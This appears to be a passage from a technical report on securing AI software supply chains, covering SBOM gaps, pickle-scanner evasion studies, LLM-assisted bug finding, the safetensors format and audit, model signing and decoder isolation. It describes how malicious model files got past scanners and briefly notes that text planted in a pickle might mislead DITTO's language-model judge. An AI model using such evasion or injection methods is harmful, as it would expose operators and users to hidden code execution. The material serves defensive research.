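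In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published additional elements for AI systems, which are also voluntary. For each model, the list should include its producer, its version, a hash of its files, and its lineage, such as the earlier model it was adapted from. A supplier can also record that one piece of software is "largely derived from" another, which covers *forks* (separately developed copies of a project) and old versions with newer fixes added. This relationship could document copied code, but only if somebody remembers the copy, and a project that copied a single thirty-line function would hardly count as "largely derived" from the source.

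An operator can also learn less from a model's hash than from a program's because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can repeat a training run and get exactly the same weights. The operator can use the hash to confirm which file they have, but not to verify the producer's account of how it was made.

### How complete the lists are

SBOM tools miss many components, even among declared dependencies. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested several tools on real software projects whose dependencies the researchers had established separately. Every tool found less than 58.5% of those dependencies, and accuracy in identifying suppliers and licences was below 20%. The tools perform poorly partly because many projects don't list their dependencies in a machine-readable form.

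Tools also list packages that a product doesn't use, which can produce warnings about code that never runs. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found this problem, along with errors in tracing transitive dependencies in Python, JavaScript and Rust. When a tool misses a package, it can also miss that package's flaws. None of these results is specific to AI software, but AI projects use the same package managers and depend heavily on Python.

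The way a tool finds components explains some of what it misses. Microsoft's SBOM Tool, one of those compared in *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026), uses Python's package installer, pip, to list the packages that would be installed. For C, the tool reads files written for package managers, which don't list a library that someone copied into the project's source folder. As a fallback for older Python projects, the tool also ran `setup.py`, the project's own installation script. That script is an ordinary program, so inventorying an untrusted project this way runs its author's code.

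CISA's guidance asks SBOM authors to state what they don't know, but they can only do this for gaps they have noticed. TechInformed objects in its headline that the guidance has no test for missing components. An SBOM could have all 17 fields filled in for every component it lists and still leave out a bundled video decoder.

Even with a complete list of components, a scanner can find only the flaws recorded in its vulnerability database. Nguyen and colleagues found that security discussions in AI projects were growing much faster than formal CVE reports. About 1% of the discussions they collected contained explicit security terms such as "CVE" or "vulnerability", but a trained classifier identified 14% as being about security. They also read 100 randomly chosen discussions without those terms and judged 18 to be about security, so 14% is plausible. Their definition of security is broad enough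 to include accidental problems, and many of these discussions would never warrant a CVE number. Still, they cite earlier research in which problems took up to 392 days to reach a public database, and a scanner that relies on the database can't detect them until then.

### What each method can find

| Route of inheritance | What a package list usually shows | When a dependency scanner warns | What can fill the gap |
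|---|---|---|---|
| Declared dependencies | The package and its version, with omissions | When that version has a known flaw | A list made from the installed system |
| Bundled libraries | Only the outer package | When someone has issued a warning about the outer package | Binary analysis |
| Copied code | Only the project that contains the copy | When that project gets its own CVE | Code-clone detection |
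| Old behaviour kept for compatibility | The package and its version | When the old behaviour has its own CVE | Reachability analysis; tests with old files |

*Binary analysis* searches compiled files for version numbers stored as text, function names, and byte sequences typical of a particular library. It can find a copy of FFmpeg that no package list mentions, but the version number doesn't always show whether that copy is safe. Ubuntu patched the JPEG2000 flaw in its FFmpeg 6.1.1, for example, but a tool that relied on the version alone would still report it.

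*Code-clone detection* compares source code instead of names. A typical tool removes comments and spacing, replaces variable names with placeholders, cuts the result into short overlapping pieces and calculates a fingerprint for each. Two files that share many fingerprints probably have a common origin. This method suits the part of ShadowMQ that spread by copying, but it would be much less useful when two teams made the same mistake independently. After finding a copy, a reviewer still has to check whether anyone has fixed it since.

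*Reachability analysis* checks whether a program can reach a flawed function. It starts where outside data enters, follows every function call from there, and reports the chains that end at the dangerous code. Liu, Meng and colleagues found their 22 routes to pickle this way, including one through PyTorch's old tar format. PyTorch had stopped writing such files years earlier, so a search of current documentation or newly saved models would probably have missed that route.

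The same researchers, Liu, Meng and colleagues, tested a related method in their work for *The Art of Hide and Seek*. They searched three common Python libraries and Python's standard library for functions that contain a risky operation, such as running text as code. They found about 1,800, then used an analysis to keep only those where data supplied by a caller could reach the risky operation, which left 447. The analysis was right about all 150 functions in a sample of those it kept. In a sample of 150 that it discarded, eight (5.3%) were potentially exploitable. If that rate holds for all the discarded functions, the analysis wrongly discarded about 70.

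Most of those errors arose when one function stored data in an object and another function used it later. Python programs can also choose a function while running, as Hydra does when it reads a name from a model's settings. Analyzing the source code can't determine which name a stranger will supply. Reachability analysis is therefore a good way to decide which flaws to fix first, but weaker evidence that an operator can leave a flaw alone.

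### How pickle scanners decide

Pickle scanners inspect a model file before anyone loads it. They read the pickle's instructions without executing them and check the names of the functions it would import against a list. ModelScan uses a list of forbidden names and flags any file that contains one. Fickling uses a list of approved names and flags everything else. Picklescan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, uses both kinds of list.

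Lists of forbidden functions miss cases because Python offers many indirect ways to do the same thing. Only a few basic functions can run text as code or start another program, and every scanner checks for them. But Python's libraries contain thousands of convenience functions, and some of these are wrappers that call the basic functions internally. A pickle that calls one of these wrappers has to name only the wrapper, which may sound harmless and won't be on the list. Each new release of a popular library can add more wrappers.

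Approved lists avoid this problem but reject harmless models that need anything else, as PyTorch's list does with YOLO.

Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four flaws in the picklescan scanner that let malicious files through. In one, picklescan didn't recognise a function that could install a harmful package. The other three concerned the archives that hold PyTorch models. Picklescan relied on file extensions to find pickles inside an archive, and it was stricter than PyTorch about damaged or inconsistent archives. It could therefore fail on a file that PyTorch would still load, or overlook part of it. The maintainer fixed all four flaws by version 0.0.23.

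Liu, Meng and colleagues then tested version 0.0.26, along with ModelScan and two online services that check models on Hugging Face, one of them from the security company Protect AI. Their first test used the 22 loading routes with a malicious function that any scanner should recognise. Nineteen of the routes got past all four scanners, because the scanners didn't unpack the files the way the machine-learning libraries did. Protect AI's service did best and dealt with three routes, though not all of them completely.

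In the second test, the researchers put less familiar functions in ordinary pickle files that every scanner could open. They had found 133 functions that an attacker could use, more than half of them in Python's standard library, which nearly every Python user has installed. Protect AI's service missed 89% of the functions, and the other three scanners missed nearly all. In a third test, the researchers used nine kinds of malformed file that the libraries would load but that could make a scanner stop with an error. Seven of the nine got past all four scanners.

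These figures measure how well scanners detect malicious files made by someone who has studied the scanners, not how many malicious files on Hugging Face go unnoticed. Most malicious models that researchers have found there were much cruder. Protect AI accepted some of the findings, improved its service and paid the researchers $6,000, while more than 40 of their reports were still awaiting review.

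Library maintainers handled loading routes differently. Keras's developers closed one in version 3.9.0, but TorchServe's developers considered a similar one an intended feature. NVIDIA fixed one in NeMo and postponed a decision on another for a year because it couldn't find a fix that left the program usable.

### False alarms and files that scanners can't read

Qin and colleagues tested their own scanner, DITTO, and three others on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could read.

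| Scanner | Basis for its decision | Files read, of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden names | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Picklescan | Both kinds of list | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Approved names | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | How the file uses each function | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

Picklescan's 0% miss rate overstates its performance because it excludes seven malicious files that the scanner couldn't read, all from the unusually packaged files of Liu, Meng and colleagues. ModelScan marked seven malicious files as safe and, judging by its percentage, failed to read about nine more. It therefore gave no warning for roughly 16 of the 92 malicious files, or 17%.

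The service that displays a scan's result determines what happens after a failed scan. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the scanners on Hugging Face with malicious models in the format of Skops, a Python library for sharing models. None of the scanners supported the format, and Hugging Face labelled the models "Safe". It also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they had Lambda layers, because it displays the most severe result from any scanner. A separate label for files that no scanner could check would serve users better.

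False alarms matter more than the percentages suggest because malicious models are rare. Let *q* be the share of models that are malicious, *d* the share of those that a scanner detects, and *f* the share of harmless models that it flags. The proportion of alerts that are real is then

*dq* / (*dq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

Casey and colleagues found about one malicious model in 930. With that value for *q* and the rates in the table, about one picklescan alert in 270 would be real, compared with one in 50 for ModelScan and one in seven or eight for DITTO. Someone who has dismissed two hundred false alarms will probably dismiss the next alert too. These estimates are rough because neither set of models was a random sample.

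DITTO flags fewer harmless files because it examines what a pickle does with each function. To avoid the packaging problem, it lets the machine-learning library open the file, then takes over just before the pickle would run. It works through the pickle's instructions, recording each risky call instead of making it. A language model reads the relevant part of this record and judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model.

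The quality of that judgement depends on the language model. DITTO normally uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which produced the results in the table. In 7 of the 20 false alarms over three runs, DeepSeek's explanation described normal behaviour, but its verdict was still "malicious". With GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model than the leading ones, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no errors.

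An attacker could also write text into a pickle to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues report a preliminary test in which one such attempt failed, but they don't rule out that better attempts could succeed. They built both the scanner and the test set, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than the near-perfect score. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the other scanners, which seems a short wait for a model that someone may use for months.

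### Fuzzing and what it misses

Scanners look for known flaws and familiar signs of malice, while *fuzzing* can find new flaws in a parser. A program called a fuzzer creates huge numbers of malformed files, gives them to the parser and checks for crashes. Most modern fuzzers track which parts of the parser each file reaches. When a file reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further, so the files gradually reach deeper into the parser. Many memory errors don't cause a crash on their own, so developers often add a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it reads or writes outside a buffer.

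Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg for years, and it still has serious flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a 16-year-old flaw in its decoder for H.264, a very common video format. The company's language model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw. Anthropic says that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026).

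An H.264 decoder divides each frame into *slices*, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of pixels belongs to. Each entry in the table is a 16-bit number from 0 to 65,535, and FFmpeg also used 65,535 to mean "no slice". It counted slices with a larger type of number that could go far beyond 65,535. Normal videos have only a few slices per frame, so their slice numbers never reached 65,535. In a frame with enough slices, one of them would be numbered 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat a position outside the picture as part of that slice and write past the end of a buffer.

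A fuzzer could easily run this line, but triggering the flaw also required a frame with tens of thousands of valid slices, which random changes to a normal video are very unlikely to produce. Tracking which lines a test runs would have given the fuzzer little guidance towards such a frame, because it doesn't show which values have been tried, and a frame with 40,000 slices uses the same code as a frame with 400.

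The history of the flaw also shows that later code changes can make a clean test result out of date. FFmpeg's developers introduced the marker in 2003, but it became dangerous only when they reorganised the code in 2010, so earlier testing would have found nothing to exploit. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, since it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to turn into a working attack.

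### Bug finding with language models

A language model can find mismatched number types by reading and reasoning about the code, which a fuzzer can't do. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a project's source code in an isolated container and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies then worked on different files, ran the program to test for suspected vulnerabilities, and wrote reports. Another copy reviewed the reports and removed those that were correct but unimportant.

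Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found flaws in the H.264, H.265 and AV1 decoders, among others. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including one that was 27 years old. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but the total is the more useful figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

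Anthropic also tested its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that continuously fuzzes important software. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took complete control of the program in ten cases. Two earlier Anthropic models each caused about 250 to 275 of the milder crashes and never took control. Different crashes can have the same cause, so there may be fewer separate flaws than crashes, but the results show that years of fuzzing had missed many.

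In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of additional flaws of high or critical severity. Their evidence came from 198 reports that security contractors, paid by Anthropic, had checked by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of these reports and were within one level in 98%. The estimate of thousands assumes that the remaining reports are equally accurate.

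Findings that maintainers have accepted are better evidence, and there were far fewer of them. FFmpeg 8.1 included fixes for three of the model's discoveries, and PiunikaWeb reports that FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for sending patches that worked. But as of 7 April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. They had probably not yet seen most of the rest, because Anthropic had its contractors check the most serious reports before sending them.

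In April, Anthropic published hashes of some unreleased vulnerability reports. When it releases a report, anyone can calculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The hash can't show that the flaw is real, so outsiders still have to wait for the details or a maintainer's fix.

A search of real software also does not show how many flaws the model missed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, could measure this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ended in 2025, because the organisers had planted flaws in open-source programs for automated systems to find and repair. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

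Most of the published Mythos findings are memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm. If AddressSanitizer stops the program, the error is real, which is why Carlini and colleagues report no false alarms from FFmpeg. No such test exists for a Keras setting that fails to cover older files or a socket that accepts messages from unknown senders, so somebody has to decide what the software was supposed to do, as in the dispute over Ray. A model's success with decoders is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find those flaws.

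### Who checks the reports

The effort needed to find flaws has fallen faster than the effort needed to fix them. A maintainer who gets a report has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it matters, write or review a patch, and make sure the patch doesn't break anything. Many open-source projects rely on volunteers for this work. At four hours each, a thousand reports would take one person about two years of full-time work, and reports about a complicated decoder would probably take longer.

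Carlini and colleagues say they check reports before sending them to avoid flooding maintainers. They say they may eventually have to relax this human review, which would shift some of the checking to the projects. Other people who use language models to look for bugs may not check their reports at all. An invented flaw can take a maintainer as long to investigate as a real one, which leaves less of their limited spare time for real flaws.

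The lack of a reply from SGLang's maintainers suggests that some projects already struggle with even a handful of reports. A working patch, such as those Anthropic sent to FFmpeg, saves maintainers from having to write the fix themselves. Distributions and packagers then have to deliver the fix, and they took months to deliver the one for FFmpeg's JPEG2000 flaw.

### When support ends

An unmaintained component can appear to have fewer problems than a maintained one. Nobody investigates its flaws or publishes new versions, so a dependency scanner may have nothing to report. For example, an operator who checks only for known vulnerabilities might not notice that TorchServe's developers have archived it.

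End-of-support dates would help, but suppliers publish them in many places and forms. OpenEoX, a project of the standards organisation OASIS, aims to give them a common machine-readable format. A tool could then match the dates with an SBOM and warn an operator months before support ends. The tool would need both the dates and the SBOM, because none of the 17 fields in CISA's SBOM guidance is an end-of-support date.

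End-of-support dates work best for commercial products with a planned lifetime. Volunteers often stop maintaining a project without announcing it, or keep the project going but abandon one part. vLLM's developers still support vLLM, but they decided not to fix a flaw in its old engine. A single end-of-support date for the whole product would not show this.

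## Replacing unsafe formats, loaders and parsers

Operators who find pickle files or an old C decoder in their systems can patch each flaw as it appears, or switch to a format or decoder that rules out that whole class of flaw. Switching is easiest for model weights, because a simple format for them already exists, and much harder for video decoders.

### Safetensors, byte by byte

Safetensors files contain no instructions that import or call anything. The first eight bytes give the length of a JSON header, which lists each tensor's name, data type, shape and position. The tensors' values follow as raw bytes.

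Take a small layer with two tensors of 32-bit numbers: `bias`, which holds two numbers, and `weight`, which has two rows of three. Each number takes four bytes, so the tensors take 8 and 24 bytes. Their header is:

```
{"bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]},"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[8,32]}}
```

This is 118 characters long. The library adds two spaces to reach a multiple of eight, which keeps the numbers that follow aligned in memory.

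| Bytes in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The header's length, 120 |
| 8 to 127 | The header and two spaces |
| 128 to 135 | The two numbers in `bias` |
| 136 to 159 | The six numbers in `weight` |

The two values under `data_offsets` are a tensor's start and end, counted from the first byte after the header. According to the official reader's source code, Docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, a file has to meet these conditions before a program can use its tensors:

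1. The header is no longer than 100 million bytes and fits inside the file.
2. The first tensor starts at 0, and every other tensor starts exactly where the previous one ends.
3. Each tensor's end minus its start equals its number of elements multiplied by the size of each element.
4. The eight opening bytes, the header and the tensors add up to the length of the file.

The example passes, since 2 × 4 = 8, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and 8 + 120 + 32 = 160. If an attacker moves `weight` to [4, 28] so that it overlaps `bias`, its size is still right, but it no longer starts at 8, so the reader rejects the file. If the attacker instead declares a shape of 2 by 4 and a position of [8, 40], the size and position agree, but the parts add up to 168 bytes and the file has only 160, so the reader rejects it too. Ollama's GGUF loader didn't make an equivalent comparison, which is why it copied other data from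 the server's memory.

The ban on overlaps makes it harder to save models that use one tensor in two places. Pickle can store such a tensor once and refer to it twice, but safetensors doesn't support shared tensors, as Casey and colleagues note. Developers have to store the tensor twice or have their own code reconnect the two places after loading.

### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, EleutherAI (an AI research group) and the company Stability AI wanted an outside review of safetensors before making it their default. Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on the review in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings. The reviewers rated three as medium severity, three as low, three as informational and none as high. They left the last finding unrated because they didn't know how Hugging Face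 used the affected script.

One medium-severity finding was that the reader didn't compare the tensors' total size with the length of the file, so anyone could add data after the last tensor. The consultants used this to make *polyglots*, files that are valid in two formats at once. One was both a safetensors model and a Keras model. A security tool could inspect the harmless model while an application loaded the other one. The consultants' report is itself a polyglot that opens as a PDF and unzips into four samples. Hugging Face fixed the problem by rejecting files with extra data at the end.

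Another finding concerned duplicate names in the JSON header. If a header lists the same tensor name twice, the official reader rejects the file, but Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the second entry and a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first. Two programs could therefore load different weights from the same file. Hugging Face responded by improving the documentation, which helps only if developers of other readers follow it.

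Trail of Bits counted nine of the ten findings as resolved, though for three of them Hugging Face had only changed the documentation or added a warning. The unresolved finding concerned tensors with no elements. Hugging Face began rejecting them, then reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors, so the format had an exception for compatibility before it was a year old.

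The consultants also recommended replacing JSON with a purpose-built binary header and adding a version number, preferably before more people adopted the format. The format still has neither, and either change would now cause trouble for existing files and every program that reads them. The code also still differs from the rules in smaller ways. The format's description in Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the official reader's check for this is commented out, next to a reminder to add it in version 0.4.0, and the library has since reached version 0.7.0. The missing check probably does little harm, because the reader still rejects a header that isn't valid JSON.

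EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* claims more in its title than a week's review can establish. Trail of Bits warns that the findings from its review are not a complete list. The format's later record is good, though. Snyk lists no direct vulnerabilities in the Python package, and the checks are simple enough for one person to read in an afternoon.

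### Adoption and conversion

Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says "tens of thousands of models" use it. The actual number is probably much higher, since the site hosts well over a million models.

Download figures suggest that pickle will remain in use for years. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted 4,553 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on the site. More than 500 pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. The later count by Qin and colleagues suggests that publishers of new models have mostly stopped using pickle.

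In April 2026, Hugging Face handed the safetensors trademark, code repository and governance to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The project's two main developers still lead the daily work. They are also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use safetensors to save models. This could matter more than any warning about pickle, because many people use their framework's default format. PyTorch would still need another format for files that hold more than tensors.

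Converting an old model is itself risky because the converter must first load the pickle file. Dahlgren and colleagues found that Hugging Face's conversion script loaded PyTorch files without the `weights_only` restriction, so anyone who converted a malicious model would have run its code. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step but kept the script.

The danger is greater when a shared service converts the models. The security company HiddenLayer examined Hugging Face's conversion service, and *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes HiddenLayer's demonstration of an attack on safetensors that began with a malicious PyTorch model. An attacker who controlled such a service could alter the weights of every model it converted. The altered files would still meet the format's requirements, which cover sizes and positions but not whether the weights are correct.

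Anyone converting a pickled model from an unknown source should load it with `weights_only` enabled, in a version of PyTorch without the known flaws in that setting, and compare the outputs of the original and converted models. Deleting the pickle file afterwards completes the conversion but breaks any program that loads it by name, so many publishers keep both files.

### What safetensors leaves unprotected

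The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) says that Safetensors prevents arbitrary code execution. This is true of the weights file, but a model usually comes with several other files, which can still introduce code.

Configuration files are the best-documented example of a risk that remains after a project switches to a safe weight format. Uni2TS read its weights only from safetensors files, yet a text setting could make it run code. In Transformers, a malicious `config.json` could bypass `trust_remote_code`, whatever format the weights were in.

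Transformers version 5.2.0 had a related flaw in its support for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two pictures. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), one part of the loading process read `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration, so a publisher could set it to true and override a user who had set it to false.

Text models also need a tokenizer, which comes in separate files. Most tokenizers are lists of word fragments and rules for combining them, but some publishers supply theirs as Python code. Safetensors doesn't protect users from that code either, so they have to rely on the `trust_remote_code` setting and on the program that reads the tokenizer files.

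Training checkpoints often mix file formats. To resume an interrupted run exactly, a program needs the state of its random number generator as well as the weights. The Trainer class in Transformers kept that state in a PyTorch file called `rng_state.pth`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2288* (2026) reports that Trainer loaded this file without setting `weights_only`, which let a malicious checkpoint run code on PyTorch versions before 2.6. The flaw, CVE-2026-1839, has a CVSS score of 7.8. Corgea's *HuggingFace Transformers allows for arbitrary code execution in the `Trainer` class* lists 5.0.0rc3 as the first fixed version. Users who saw safetensors weights in a checkpoint folder could easily have assumed the whole folder was safe.

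PyTorch Image Models, a Hugging Face library of vision models, had a similar vulnerability, deserializing untrusted data from checkpoints. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), a researcher reported it in February 2026 and the advisory appeared in July. Version 1.0.26 fixes it.

### PickleBall's custom lists

Some pickle models can't easily move to safetensors because they contain custom objects. PyTorch rejects these objects, which aren't on its short approved list, and library developers sometimes respond by turning the check off. The text-processing library flair does this in its loading function, so people who follow the instructions for one of its models, which has over a million downloads, load it without the check.

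PickleBall, a research tool by Kellas and colleagues, creates a different list of approved functions for each library. A harmless model needs only the functions that rebuild its own objects, and PickleBall can largely work these out from the library's source code. It doesn't need the program that trained the model, which publishers rarely release.

PickleBall's analysis starts with the class of object that the library is meant to load. If that class has its own `__reduce__` method, PickleBall approves the function that the method returns. Otherwise it approves the class and moves on to its subclasses and the types of its attributes, repeating these steps for every new class until none are left. This produces a list of names that a pickle may import and a shorter list of those it may call.

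In Kellas and colleagues' small example library, PickleBall approves the `Model` class and moves on to the `Tensor` inside it. The function that restores the tensor by reading weights from disk goes on both lists. If a file names a function that runs operating-system commands, PickleBall blocks that function because the library doesn't need it to rebuild a model.

A modified pickle machine applies the lists when somebody loads a model. If the file imports an unapproved name, the machine substitutes an inactive placeholder and stops with an error only if something later tries to use it. This allowed twelve of the flair models in the test to work even though they contained leftover training details that the analysis had missed, because loading and running the models didn't require those details.

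Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on their 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. They tried every malicious model against the lists for each of the 16 libraries, 1,344 combinations, and no model ran its harmful code. A harmless model passed only if it loaded and gave the same answer as without PickleBall.

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded with PyTorch's list | Loaded and run with PickleBall |
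|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

The MeloTTS row may be unfair to PickleBall because the test of PyTorch's list covered only loading. Both models that failed with PickleBall had loaded correctly, but each opened a second pickle while running, and that pickle called an unapproved function.

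Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models. Kellas and colleagues trace these to inconsistent names, where a model refers to `models.common.Conv` but the same class is named `yolov5.models.common.Conv` in the library. If fixing the names made all 44 work, the success rate would rise to about 97%.

The perfect result against malicious models is not conclusive, because their creators weren't trying to get past PickleBall. Its lists of allowed imports are also much longer than models need. The models in the test imported between 3 and 63 different names, while the lists allowed between 767 and 1,816. The lists of functions that a pickle may call are shorter, with 61 to 64 entries, but no model needed more than 11. An attacker might be able to do harm by combining approved functions or giving them unexpected arguments. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but don't rule one out.

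PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, and it has to repeat the analysis only when the library's code changes. Loading took 1.75% longer at the median and 2.62% longer on average than with a version of the pickle machine written in Python. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so users would probably notice a larger slowdown, though the pickle is a small part of most PyTorch files.

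To set up the analysis, the researchers manually edited the source code of five of the 16 libraries, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, because their analysis software couldn't follow some newer Python features. Users wouldn't have to do this work if library developers generated the lists and shipped them with each release.

### What a valid signature proves

Safetensors and PickleBall limit what a file can do, whoever made it. Model signing instead helps a user confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. The publisher has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone can have. To sign a model, the publisher calculates a hash of the file and combines it with the private key:

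signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file).

The user recalculates the hash from the downloaded file and checks it against the signature with the public key. If even one byte has changed, the check fails. With HMAC, which NVIDIA added to its inference server, anyone who can check a message can also forge one, because both sides share the same key. A public key can only be used to check signatures, so a publisher can safely give it to anyone.

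A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. Checking it would expose a change made by a compromised download site or conversion service, unless the attacker also had the key. The user also needs a trustworthy way to learn which public key belongs to the publisher, because an attacker who can replace both the model and the key on a web page can make a forged model pass the check.

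A valid signature doesn't show that a model file is harmless. A malicious publisher can sign a pickle that steals passwords, and it will run just as it would unsigned. Even an honest publisher can unknowingly sign a model that an earlier supplier tampered with. If an attacker controls a conversion service that signs its own output, the models the attacker alters will also have valid signatures.

Signatures also stay valid after someone discovers a flaw in the signed file. If OpenCV's packagers had signed the wheel that reportedly contained FFmpeg 5.1.6, the signature would have correctly confirmed that the wheel, with its old decoder, came from them. Polyglots are also a problem because a signature covers a file's bytes, not how a program interprets them. Two applications could check the same signature on the same file and then load different models.

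Publishers should sign a list of hashes for every file in a model's repository. If they sign only the weights, an attacker can change the configuration file without invalidating the signature.

### Parsers in memory-safe languages

Simpler model formats and signatures don't help much with photographs and videos. Users will continue to send JPEG and H.264 files, so developers have to keep supporting these formats and replace the parsers that read them.

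A *memory-safe* language prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has reserved. Python is memory-safe but too slow for decoding video. Rust is also memory-safe and is nearly as fast as C. Its compiler rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it, and the compiled program checks buffer positions as it runs, unless the compiler can prove a check unnecessary.

The official safetensors reader is written in Rust, which limited the harm possible from a bug found in the 2023 audit. The reader multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking whether the result fit in a 64-bit number. A shape of 2^32 by 2^32 has 2^64 elements, one more than the largest 64-bit number, so the result wrapped round to 0. A tensor with that shape and no data would therefore have passed the size check. A C program that relied on the shape could then have read far beyond the data, as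 Ollama did, whereas the Rust program would have stopped with an error. A malicious file could have crashed a service this way, but it couldn't have exposed other users' data. Hugging Face has since added the missing check.

Dahlgren and colleagues rated the library's memory safety as strong but its arithmetic and input validation as weak. Programmers can make the same mistakes in Rust as in C, but Rust limits the damage.

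Rust also lets programmers mark parts of a program `unsafe`, which permits operations that the compiler can't check. The safetensors library had no such code, but the part that connects it to Python had a little for *memory mapping*, which lets a program use a file on disk as if it were already in memory. Rust can't guarantee safety there because another program might change the file while it is mapped. Reviewers looking for memory errors in a Rust parser can start with the `unsafe` parts, whereas in C almost any line could contain one.

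In the attack on vLLM, the same protection would have stopped an ordinary Rust decoder at the end of the undersized buffer, so the malformed video would have crashed the program without giving the attacker control.

Rewriting decoders is slow and expensive, though. A new decoder has to handle the same odd files as the old one, or users will go back to the old one. Speed is another obstacle. FFmpeg's developers wrote some of the code that runs most often in assembly language, which consists of instructions for one type of processor and which the Rust compiler can't check. Keeping the assembly therefore leaves some of the risk in place, but replacing it may make the decoder much slower.

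DARPA's TRACTOR programme (short for Translating All C to Rust) aims to automate this work. Direct translation is relatively easy but does little to make the code safer. C programs use *pointers*, which hold an address without recording how much memory is available there or which part of the program should release it. A tool that copies every pointer into Rust has to mark the code that uses them `unsafe`, and the original flaws may survive. A useful tool has to infer the missing information from the rest of the program, much as an experienced programmer would, and then show that the new version behaves like the old one.

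Operators can often get part of the benefit sooner by removing decoders they don't need. Packagers can choose which formats to include when they compile FFmpeg, and the vLLM attack would have failed against a build without JPEG2000. But someone has to maintain that custom build and install it in place of the copy that comes with OpenCV.

Adopting a memory-safe language would also leave many flaws in AI software unfixed, because much of that software is already written in one. Pickle's function calls, Keras's ignored safe mode and SGLang's open sockets were all in Python code that used memory correctly. A Rust decoder inside a Python wheel can also become outdated, as OpenCV's copy of FFmpeg did.

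## Isolating components that cannot be fixed

Ubuntu's maintainers have left the JPEG2000 flaw unfixed in the FFmpeg packages of three releases, and TorchServe no longer has developers to fix anything. Operators who have to keep software like this can still *isolate* it by running it where a successful attacker would gain little. Isolation also helps against undiscovered flaws, because it limits what a component can do regardless of the flaw.

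### What a video decoder needs

The *principle of least privilege* is that a program should have only the access its job requires. A video decoder needs only the bytes of the video, some memory and processor time, and a buffer for the finished frames. It doesn't need a network connection because, according to OSV, vLLM downloads each video before passing it on. The decoder also doesn't need passwords, model weights or the ability to start other programs.

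A decoder inside vLLM's API server shares the server's memory and permissions, as any library does with the program that calls it. An attacker who takes over the decoder can therefore read other users' requests in that process, use any credentials the process holds and send messages to the engine core. They can probably also copy the model's weights from disk, since a server's processes often run under the same user account.

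In *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) apply the principle to web browsers. They argue that an attacker who controls a well-isolated image decoder could at worst change how pictures look. Isolating the JavaScript engine would achieve much less, because it is meant to run a website's code and an attacker who controls it already controls the page. Ray's job interface has the same problem because it is meant to run commands.

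### Separate processes with system-call filters

An operating system normally stops one process from reading another's memory, so moving the decoder into its own process protects the data in the server's memory. But the decoder could still open files or connect to the network. A program does these things through *system calls*, which are requests to the kernel. On Linux, a developer can use seccomp to list the calls a process may make, and the kernel refuses the rest. A decoder needs only a few calls, mostly to allocate memory, run threads and use the channels that the server opened for it.

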